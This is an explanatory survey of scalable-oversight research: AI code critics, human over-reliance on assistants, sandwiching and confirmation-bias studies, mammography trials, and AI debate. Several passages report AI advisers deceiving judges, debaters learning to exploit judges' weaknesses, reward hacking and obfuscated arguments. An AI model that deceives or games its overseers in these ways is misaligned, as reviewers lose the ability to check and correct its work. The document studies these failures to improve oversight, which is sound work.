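GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers added few. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and mostly looked at the places it had flagged. They reported more problems than developers without help, but the extra ones were minor. The differences in time and confidence could have been due to chance, and with only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real benefit. GPT-4 also had no special training as a critic and worked from a one-line instruction.

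Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before consulting the AI review. This would protect their ability to find errors independently, but it would not save time.

### A place to look

A critique can give the reviewer a reason she can check, whereas she has to take a bare verdict such as "unsafe" on trust. For example, CriticGPT reviewed a function that should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's address began with those characters. CriticGPT's critique was that someone could get around this check with a similarly named folder. A reviewer can confirm this by thinking of a folder called "/safedir-old", whose address begins the same way. She then knows why the code is unsafe and can explain it to a colleague without the assistant.

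AI-written critiques increase people's capacity for oversight, and they can find errors in places where people wouldn't have looked. Anthropic reports that its AI code reviewer, while examining a change to encryption software for the storage system TrueNAS, found an older bug in neighbouring code that was silently erasing a store of encryption keys.

The gain applies only to the flaw in question, and CriticGPT overstated other problems in the same "/safedir" function. McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs spread across many lines, which may be hard to locate or explain.

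Some comments are also much harder to check than the "/safedir" one. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, who had worked on CriticGPT and on OpenAI's later code reviewer, describes receiving comments from the later reviewer that looked wrong. Although the comments were on Trębacz's own code, it took an hour of digging to see that the AI was right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate the comments had even more trouble, because they hadn't written the code and didn't maintain it.

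When checking takes this much work, people may skip it or hand it to another AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, including reviews by AI models that had inspected the papers' code. One expert was impressed by a finding that depended on opening the raw code, which no human reviewer would have done, and wrote that the finding would undermine the paper's core data if correct. Another had specific claims to check but still relied on an AI, writing of several findings, "I checked the validity of this item using Claude Code". For one more finding, the same expert admitted not having gone through the code by hand.

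A critique can also direct attention to the wrong issue. In small tests for *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five textbook bugs on every attempt, but its success on bugs that require knowledge of a particular field ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate values between known points. In all five attempts, Claude commented on the function's assumption that the data were sorted and declared the method correct. A reviewer who checked only that comment would have missed the bug despite looking at the right function.

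### Critics trained to help other models

Since CriticGPT, researchers have developed many ways to train critics, but they often measure success by whether the critiques help another model improve. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards critiques that lead a second model to a better answer. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic in two stages to both tell good answers from bad ones and give useful feedback. The two stages address the gap Saunders and colleagues measured between detecting a flaw and explaining it.

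*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has a weaker model criticise a stronger one. The stronger model revises its answer in response to each critique, and the critique enters the training data only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a relevance check. The relevance check is included because a strong model may fix its answer even after reading a vague or irrelevant comment.

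The results in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* suggest that a critic can be useful without being more capable than the model it criticises, but they don't show whether people would find the same critiques helpful. The paper's filter also requires the correct answer, which is missing in tasks that are hard to supervise.

*EnGRICH* (2026) instead takes standards of judgement from critiques written by people and extends those standards to data that has no human explanations. This could make automatic judges better, but it uses human understanding only during training, because the resulting AI judge evaluates new cases without people.

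### AI code reviewers at work

OpenAI drew on the CriticGPT research to build a code reviewer that it now runs on every proposed change inside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT itself wasn't suitable because it handled simpler tasks and lacked access to the surrounding code. The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs. In tests, these abilities helped GPT-5 catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

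The designers deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They want it to make the comments with the highest expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In an invented example, the reviewer suspects a bug that would take two hours to fix later, and the suspicion has a 30% chance of being right. Checking takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another quarter of an hour. The expected value of commenting is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.175 hours, or slightly below zero, so the reviewer should not comment. If the same bug would take 100 hours to fix, it should. When the reviewer makes no comment, then, the engineer can't tell whether it found nothing or had a suspicion that wasn't worth raising.

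The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments and 53% of its comments on human-written changes. By October 2025, the reviewer was also checking more than 100,000 changes a day outside OpenAI, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

These figures are good evidence that the reviewer finds many things worth fixing, but they don't measure its detection rate. Trębacz and colleagues tested it on serious bugs that people had already confirmed, and it found a large share of them even with little compute. It found fewer in AI-written code than in human-written code, and the test couldn't include bugs that everyone had overlooked. They also report, without giving a number, that fewer approved changes now need a bug fix later, which comes closest to showing that flaws are being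 caught.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from outside the AI companies, covering 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the specific code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that humans suggested. But AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted about 14,500 from each group. About 5,500 of the adopted AI suggestions concerned defects, compared with only about 330 of the human ones. The real difference is probably smaller, because people often describe a defect without writing the replacement code.

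This help came with more than 70,000 AI suggestions that nobody adopted. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 53% of developers reported AI comments that were too long or complex, 39% reported too many comments, and 32% had seen feedback that was wrong because the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project.

AI and human reviewers also wrote different kinds of comments. Zhong and colleagues classified over 95% of AI comments as reports of defects or suggestions for improvement. Almost a third of human comments on human-written code asked about its purpose or design, such as why the author was removing a component. Those questions help the reviewer understand the change even when they reveal no bug. When an AI made the first comment, at least 85% of conversations ended after that comment, although some authors changed the code without replying.

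Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk. In the talk, Trębacz reports that OpenAI has begun to see people treat the reviewer's thumbs-up as a sign that code is safe. OpenAI tracks how often bugs get through despite this approval and hasn't found this to be a prominent problem so far.

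## Do assisted reviewers do better than the assistant alone?

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT produced critiques no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. For oversight, comparing the team with the assistant alone matters more than the usual comparison between people with and without help. A weak reviewer who copies a good assistant does much better than she would unaided, so a lab that makes only the usual comparison will record a success. But the lab would get the same verdicts from the assistant alone, because she doesn't check its work.

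An assisted reviewer changes the outcome only when she overrules the assistant. Suppose the assistant's verdicts are right a share *a* of the time. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong verdicts and mistakenly overrules a share *u* of the right ones. Their accuracy together is

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)d

A reviewer with an assistant is more accurate than the assistant alone only if d/u is greater than a/(1 − a), where *a* is the assistant's accuracy, *d* is the chance that she overrules a wrong verdict, and *u* is the chance that she overrules a right one. If the assistant is right 75% of the time, she must be more than three times as likely to overrule a wrong verdict as a right one. If it is right 95% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely. As assistants improve, reviewers therefore have to become much better at telling wrong verdicts from right ones to avoid making the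 results worse.

But accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, and a lab may not. Rejecting a sound model might cause a week's delay, while approving a dangerous one could do far more harm. A lab could reasonably accept lower accuracy in exchange for a high *d*.

### People with an unreliable chatbot

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* provides the best-known evidence that people working with an assistant can do better than the assistant alone. Bowman and colleagues used a design called *sandwiching*, which Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts then grade those answers. The participants are in roughly the same position as future overseers whose AI knows more than they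 do, except that experts can check the participants' answers.

Bowman and colleagues used questions with known answers in place of the experts. One set came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. The other covered a 5,000-word story, and participants had five minutes, too little time to read it all. Participants could question a chatbot that often made mistakes.

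| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four assisted people, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat its best solo score by about ten points on both tasks. Some of their methods checked the model's answers. On the stories, they asked the model for a supporting quotation and looked for it in the text. On the exam questions, they asked about each option separately and reset the conversation in between, which exposed inconsistencies.

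But these results come from only eight people. Ten took part, and the researchers excluded the best unaided performer on each task, because someone who outscores the model can't represent an overseer who is less capable than the model. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't. This may not have mattered much, since their accuracy barely rose between the first and second half of the work. They were also overconfident: when their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

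In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) went back to the transcripts and found that people sent more messages on exam questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5). A second dataset from the same researchers showed a larger gap. Recchia and colleagues suspect that much of the gain came from people simply answering questions themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't.

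A reviewer can score well above the model by answering the questions she knows and copying the model on the rest. Suppose she knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the others, which gives her a score of 55% on her own. The model gets 65% right, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she copies the model instead of guessing, she scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65, or 79%, which is 14 points above the model, without judging any of its arguments. Now suppose a newer model gets everything she knows right, along with 90% of the other questions. It scores 94% alone, and she gets the same score by copying it on the questions she doesn't know.

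The transcripts don't prove that people followed this rule. People probably talked longer about harder questions, so the long conversations may have helped even though they ended in wrong answers more often. The pattern was also absent from the story questions, where people could check the model's claims against the text. The result on those questions still looks like evidence that people can oversee a model when they have something to check it against.

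### When people know less than the model

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on subjects they knew little about, using two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. Each of the 192 participants, recruited online, answered four questions alone and then again after talking to GPT-3.5. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. Participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always, and they received tips based on the questioning methods that had seemed to help in the earlier study. They couldn't look anything up.

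Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying its original answers. Telling half of them about a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

Each person faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 people (38%) ended up with the right answer to it. But the overall score implies that people also ended up wrong on about 18% of the questions the model had got right. They were only about twice as likely to depart from the model's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Because the model was right three times in four, they introduced more errors than they corrected, which lowered accuracy.

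People also deserve credit for only some of the 72 corrections. In 20 cases, the model gave the right answer when the participant asked. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. The other 12 included slips and cases where the participant learned nothing useful from the conversation. Catching contradictions is a skill, but Recchia and colleagues warn that it would help little against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

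Half of the participants read the model's argument for each of the two answers before questioning it. They deferred to the model less than the other participants did, and they were significantly more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group and 75% for the model alone. However, the planned tests found no significant overall benefit from the arguments, and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis of wrong answers. The result needs repeating, but it suggests that people overrule a model more readily after seeing the case against its answer.

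### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

Two biases can lead people to defer too much to a machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and give too little weight to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the more general tendency to seek out and believe evidence for what one already thinks. More checking might help a reviewer who accepts the machine's answer without looking, but it may not help one who looks and notices mainly what supports that answer.

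In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people much better conditions for checking. They hired 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and asked them to research each one online for about 20 minutes. Some could earn $15 for every correct answer. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
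|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People who saw GPT-4's answer and did research | 74% |
| People who also had GPT-4's research suggestions | 73% |
| Ten people who did research without seeing any AI answer | 73% |

People who saw GPT-4's answer and then spent 20 minutes checking it were about as accurate as GPT-4 alone or people who researched without AI. The suggestions didn't help, perhaps because too few were useful. Experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The two best people in the group without AI scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. But two others in the group without AI scored below 60%, and the group was too small and varied to show that seeing the answers did any harm.

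The change in people's confidence is more worrying. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong and even when money was at stake, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Each answer made several claims, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. A reviewer who verifies four correct steps in an argument may likewise become more confident in a conclusion that depends on a mistaken fifth step.

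The same thing could happen to a safety evaluator who never sees the model's answer but can guess it. If a lab asks her whether a highly capable model is trustworthy, she may expect that it is and then find plenty of evidence for that view.

*Confirmation Bias* (2026), the conference version of the paper, cautions that its results apply only to the simple methods it tested and provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. The results do show that extra checking time cannot be assumed to help, and that a method needs to beat simply deferring to the assistant before anyone relies on it.

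### Sending people only the uncertain cases

A lab could also ask people to check only some cases. Jain and colleagues let an AI fact-checker decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. They tested this on 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini's replies to users, and specially trained raters supplied the correct labels.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
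| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with evidence-assisted people on low-confidence sentences | 91.3% |

The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. It was right about 60.5% of these, while people were right about 71.3%. Routing these sentences to people worked because it was based on the AI's confidence score, so people didn't have to judge when to distrust the AI and couldn't overrule it on the sentences where it was usually right.

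The method depends on a confidence score that tracks accuracy, and the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported the results. It also misses the AI's confident mistakes, because people don't review those sentences. People improved the overall result, but they never saw 85% of the sentences. Based on the published figures, those sentences contained about 125 of the AI's errors, which made up about three-quarters of all the errors that remained in the best-scoring arrangement.

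On the sentences they did see, people benefited from search results and quotations but over-relied on the assistant when they also saw its reasoning and verdict. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of assistance to find out why. A verdict combined with either reasoning or a confidence score made people significantly less accurate on the sentences the assistant got wrong. Neither a verdict alone nor reasoning without a verdict had this effect.

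A likely explanation is that people can simply accept a verdict that comes with reasons, but have to draw their own conclusion from quotations. A quotation can also be accurate and useful even if the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from it. Showing the assistant's reasoning was especially risky here because people saw only sentences on which its confidence was low. But Jain and colleagues sorted the results by whether the final verdict was right, so the results don't show how people did when the evidence itself was misleading. Quotations chosen to deceive could be a much harder test.

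In a later round, after the raters had gained practice, unaided individuals from the same pool scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and the assistant's full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered it from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters could probably find good evidence themselves, so they had less to gain from the assistant and could still be misled by it.

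The raters' experience also makes the 91.3% harder to interpret. The evidence-assisted raters behind that figure included people from earlier rounds, whereas the unaided raters behind the 89.3% came from the first round. When the researchers later drew both groups from the more practised pool, routing scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with evidence-assisted ones. Some of the apparent gain from evidence may therefore have come from experience. Routing still beat the AI alone, which scored 87.7%.

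### Teams in 106 experiments

In most human–AI teams, a person sees the AI's output on every case and makes the final decision, rather than dividing up the work like this. A person had this role in more than 95% of the systems in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effects below are in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared.

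| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI assistance helped people considerably, but on average the person and the AI together did worse than the stronger of the two alone. *Complementarity*, where the team does better than either member alone, appeared mainly when people were already better judges than the AI.

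In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People alone scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, and people using the AI scored 69%, still below the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks on which the AI is stronger than the reviewer.

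The average may be too pessimistic about modern assistants. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and in many of them the AI gave only a prediction about an image or a text. A critique that points to a particular line of code gives the reviewer more to check. Very few of the experiments assigned each part of the task in advance to the human or the AI, depending on which did it better. But teams performed worse specifically on tasks that required choosing between fixed options, as approving or rejecting work does.

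Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI explanations made no significant difference overall. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same literature and found that this average may combine two opposite effects. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, human–AI teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When people had both, teams did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range included no benefit.

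This fits the idea that people need to see an assistant fail before they can learn which explanations to distrust. It would also help explain why Bowman's participants, who saw the answers to 100 questions, did better than Recchia's, who had only four questions to learn from. But none of the studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

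Giving reviewers feedback also requires knowing the correct answers. Planted errors and careful random checks can supply some of them, but reviewers would then learn when to distrust the assistant only for errors that someone knows how to plant or find.

### Breast cancer screening

A large Swedish trial provides the strongest evidence that AI assistance can improve the speed and quality of human judgement in real use. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, software gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked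 suspicious areas for them.

| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that came to light after screening | 93 | 82 |
| Radiologists' reading work | Baseline | 44% less |

In the trial, AI-supported screening found more cancers with less reading and no rise in false alarms, as we would expect if it expanded real oversight capacity. Fewer cancers came to light later, but that difference could have been due to chance, though the trial did show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by this measure. Judging from the percentages, screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers probably would not otherwise have come to light within two years. Finding them early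 may still have helped the women.

Gommers and colleagues compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. The trial had no group in which AI made the decisions alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software. It also tested AI that helps people judge images of human bodies, not the work of other AI, which, unlike those images, may be written to win the reviewer's approval.

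The same kind of help can also badly mislead, as an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
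|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise only partly protected radiologists reading mammograms. The figures compare bad advice with good advice, so they overstate how much worse people did than with no advice, and a real product that was wrong this often would probably not stay in use for long. But according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, clinicians reading chest X-rays also followed incorrect AI advice, even after being told that the system was unreliable.

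A study of trainee radiologists suggests that AI can help reviewers and also lead them to over-rely on it in the same session. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees who changed a rating after seeing the AI's output gave a fairly even mix of reasons, including that it had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. As with Recchia's freelancers, some of the added confidence came without any new reason to believe the answer.

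The results of the trial and the experiment are compatible. If software is rarely wrong and often spots what people miss, it can improve screening even though radiologists would follow many of its mistakes. Gommers and colleagues could measure whether screening had improved because many of the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed were diagnosed within two years. A lab that approves a flawed safety assessment has no comparable way to find out what its reviewers missed.

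## Can debate let a weaker judge check a stronger AI?

In most of these experiments, people had a single assistant, and nobody stood to gain by exposing its mistakes. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either of them, and each is rewarded for winning. Because each system gains by pointing out the other's mistakes, the judge may learn of mistakes she would never find herself.

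*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI. Two copies of a model state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Training on many such verdicts should push the model towards answers it can defend. Afterwards the model can answer questions without a debate. As in RLHF, a reward model can judge in place of people, so they need to judge only some of the debates. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

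### From a long claim to one step

One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, the judge can add and can tell whether a given number is prime, but has no time to check every number from 1 to 16. Six of them are prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice, one of the debaters, claims there are seven. She must then say how many of the seven are in each half of the range, and Bob, her opponent, picks the half he thinks she has counted wrong. They repeat this with that half until one number is left.

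| Round | Alice's claim | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes from 1 to 16: 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 3 primes from 9 to 16: 1 in 9–12 and 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 13 to 16: 1 in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 1 prime from 15 to 16: 15 is prime and 16 isn't | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. In each round, the judge also checks that Alice's two numbers add up to the total Alice is defending. Because that total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, however Alice divides it. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the first billion numbers would take about 30 rounds and still end with one number to test. If Alice had given the true total, Bob would have had no false half to choose, and he would have lost.

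*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to code review. One AI writes a large change, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by checking which version the live system runs, without reading the rest of the change.

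Two related proposals also split a task into parts. In *amplification*, a person breaks a question into smaller ones, an AI answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the AI on the result to help with harder questions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes *recursive reward modelling* as handing parts of the evaluation to a hierarchy of reward models that ultimately rests on human judgement. Unlike debate, where an opponent looks for the weak point in an argument, basic amplification relies on a person to think of the right smaller questions.

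### The complexity result

To analyze mathematically how far debate could expand what a judge can decide, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then compare what the algorithm can decide with different kinds of help. In the table, q is the question, H is the judge's verdict and each x is a statement by a debater.

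| Help | The answer is "yes" if | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P: those she can answer efficiently alone |
| One adviser | there is an x₁ such that H(q, x₁) | NP: those where she can efficiently check evidence for a "yes" |
| Two debaters, many rounds | there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) | PSPACE: those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

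An adviser can prove that a sudoku has a solution by showing one, but has no comparably short proof that the first player can force a win in a long board game, because the proof would have to cover every possible reply. Two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score. The sudoku problem is in the class NP, and the board game problem is in PSPACE, which contains everything in NP and which most computer scientists believe is much larger.

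Debate provides the best theoretical case that AI assistance can expand what people are able to judge. In theory, a judge who hears two AIs argue against each other can decide questions that she couldn't decide with only one adviser, however much evidence that adviser showed her.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and leave the question of whether people are good enough judges to experiments. They worry, for example, that people rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that later formal guarantees also use an algorithm as the checker. A guarantee for a human checker has to account for how often that person carries out a check incorrectly.

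### Debates about a hidden text

The first tests with people were disappointing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds to answer a two-option question about a story of around 5,000 words. They were more accurate when they saw quotations that writers had picked to support each answer, but adding the writers' arguments did not help further. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), other writers rebutted the arguments and judges had up to five minutes per judgement. The judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with the arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% with quotations alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

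In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the entire story from the judge. The debaters, many from New York University's debate team, could show her short quotations that the software confirmed were genuine. They answered each other and the judge until she chose to stop. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with AI debaters and questions from the same collection.

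| Who argued and who judged | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| GPT-4 argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| GPT-4 Turbo argued, people judged (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo argued, AI judged (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

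In the debates between people, judges saw on average only 3.5% of the story, yet their accuracy came within nine points of the estimated ceiling of 92.5%. They were still overconfident when they reported at least 95% confidence, as they were right only 88% of the time.

Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. About half the time that judges with a single adviser went wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. Debate did not help judges when the debaters were the older GPT-4, partly because it argued badly. It repeated quotations it had already used, and as an adviser it lied so clumsily that judges did better when it was lying than when it was honest.

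Khan and colleagues also made their AI systems more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. In a debate, both sides can search harder for evidence, and the side arguing for the correct answer has more to find. A single adviser arguing for the wrong answer can leave out the evidence against it, with no opponent to supply it. This matters for RLHF, which trains a single model to win approval.

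But the single adviser in these experiments is a weak comparison for debate, since it is wrong half the time and few real assistants are. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Their AI judges were as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. When an opponent argued against the adviser, the judges rejected its wrong choices much more often and its right choices slightly more often. People may have a similar weakness. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a single AI adviser was equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their own view.

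### When the judge can see the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and weaker models judged. Judges did better on every task with debate than with a single adviser assigned to argue for one answer. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the judge couldn't see the text the question was about, and even then it was no better than giving the judge the text. When the judge could see the whole problem, debate helped a little or not at all.

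Debaters can easily help a judge who can't see the story, because they can search it and give her genuine quotations that she can read as well as they can. When everyone can see the whole problem, the debaters' advantage is that they reason better, so the judge has to follow their reasoning at the disputed step. A judge who can follow it might have solved the problem alone, and otherwise she has only two confident arguments to choose between.

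The hidden-text experiments are therefore better evidence about cases where there is too much to read than about cases where the work is too hard to understand. They are still relevant to oversight, because a reviewer with 300 code changes to approve in a week is in much the same position as a judge who can't read the story.

It has been hard to test people on problems too hard for them. Researchers at New York University tried having people who couldn't program judge debates about code. They dropped the project chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were too poor at arguing for wrong answers to easy questions, according to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*.

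In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used newer models as both debaters and judges on code, logic and mathematics. Debate beat a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain ability level. This fits the finding of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) that oversight succeeds less often the further the AI's ability exceeds its overseer's. Elasky and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing the rebuttals changed almost nothing. If so, debate in that experiment worked much like an ordinary critique. They advise checking whether the judge uses the critique to verify the answer or just takes the critic's word for it.

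Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, returned to human judges and hid no text from them. They ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic, for example that such aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three short turns per side.

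| What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a confidence-weighted vote within groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected some people's mistaken beliefs, an effect that earlier experiments with fictional stories couldn't test. But guessing would have scored 50%, so 57.6% is a low score for someone whose approval others are meant to rely on. The percentages suggest that about 92 people saw a debate and 80 questioned a single adviser, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Combining several people's votes looked more promising, but letting them discuss the debate first brought no further gain.

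Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could have been due to chance. The difference between judges matters because Irving and colleagues expected models to judge most training debates.

Debate was originally meant for training AI, and the evidence on that use is newer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilled. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. In another 2026 study, debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In October 2026, Bodkin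 and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a more basic problem. When they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

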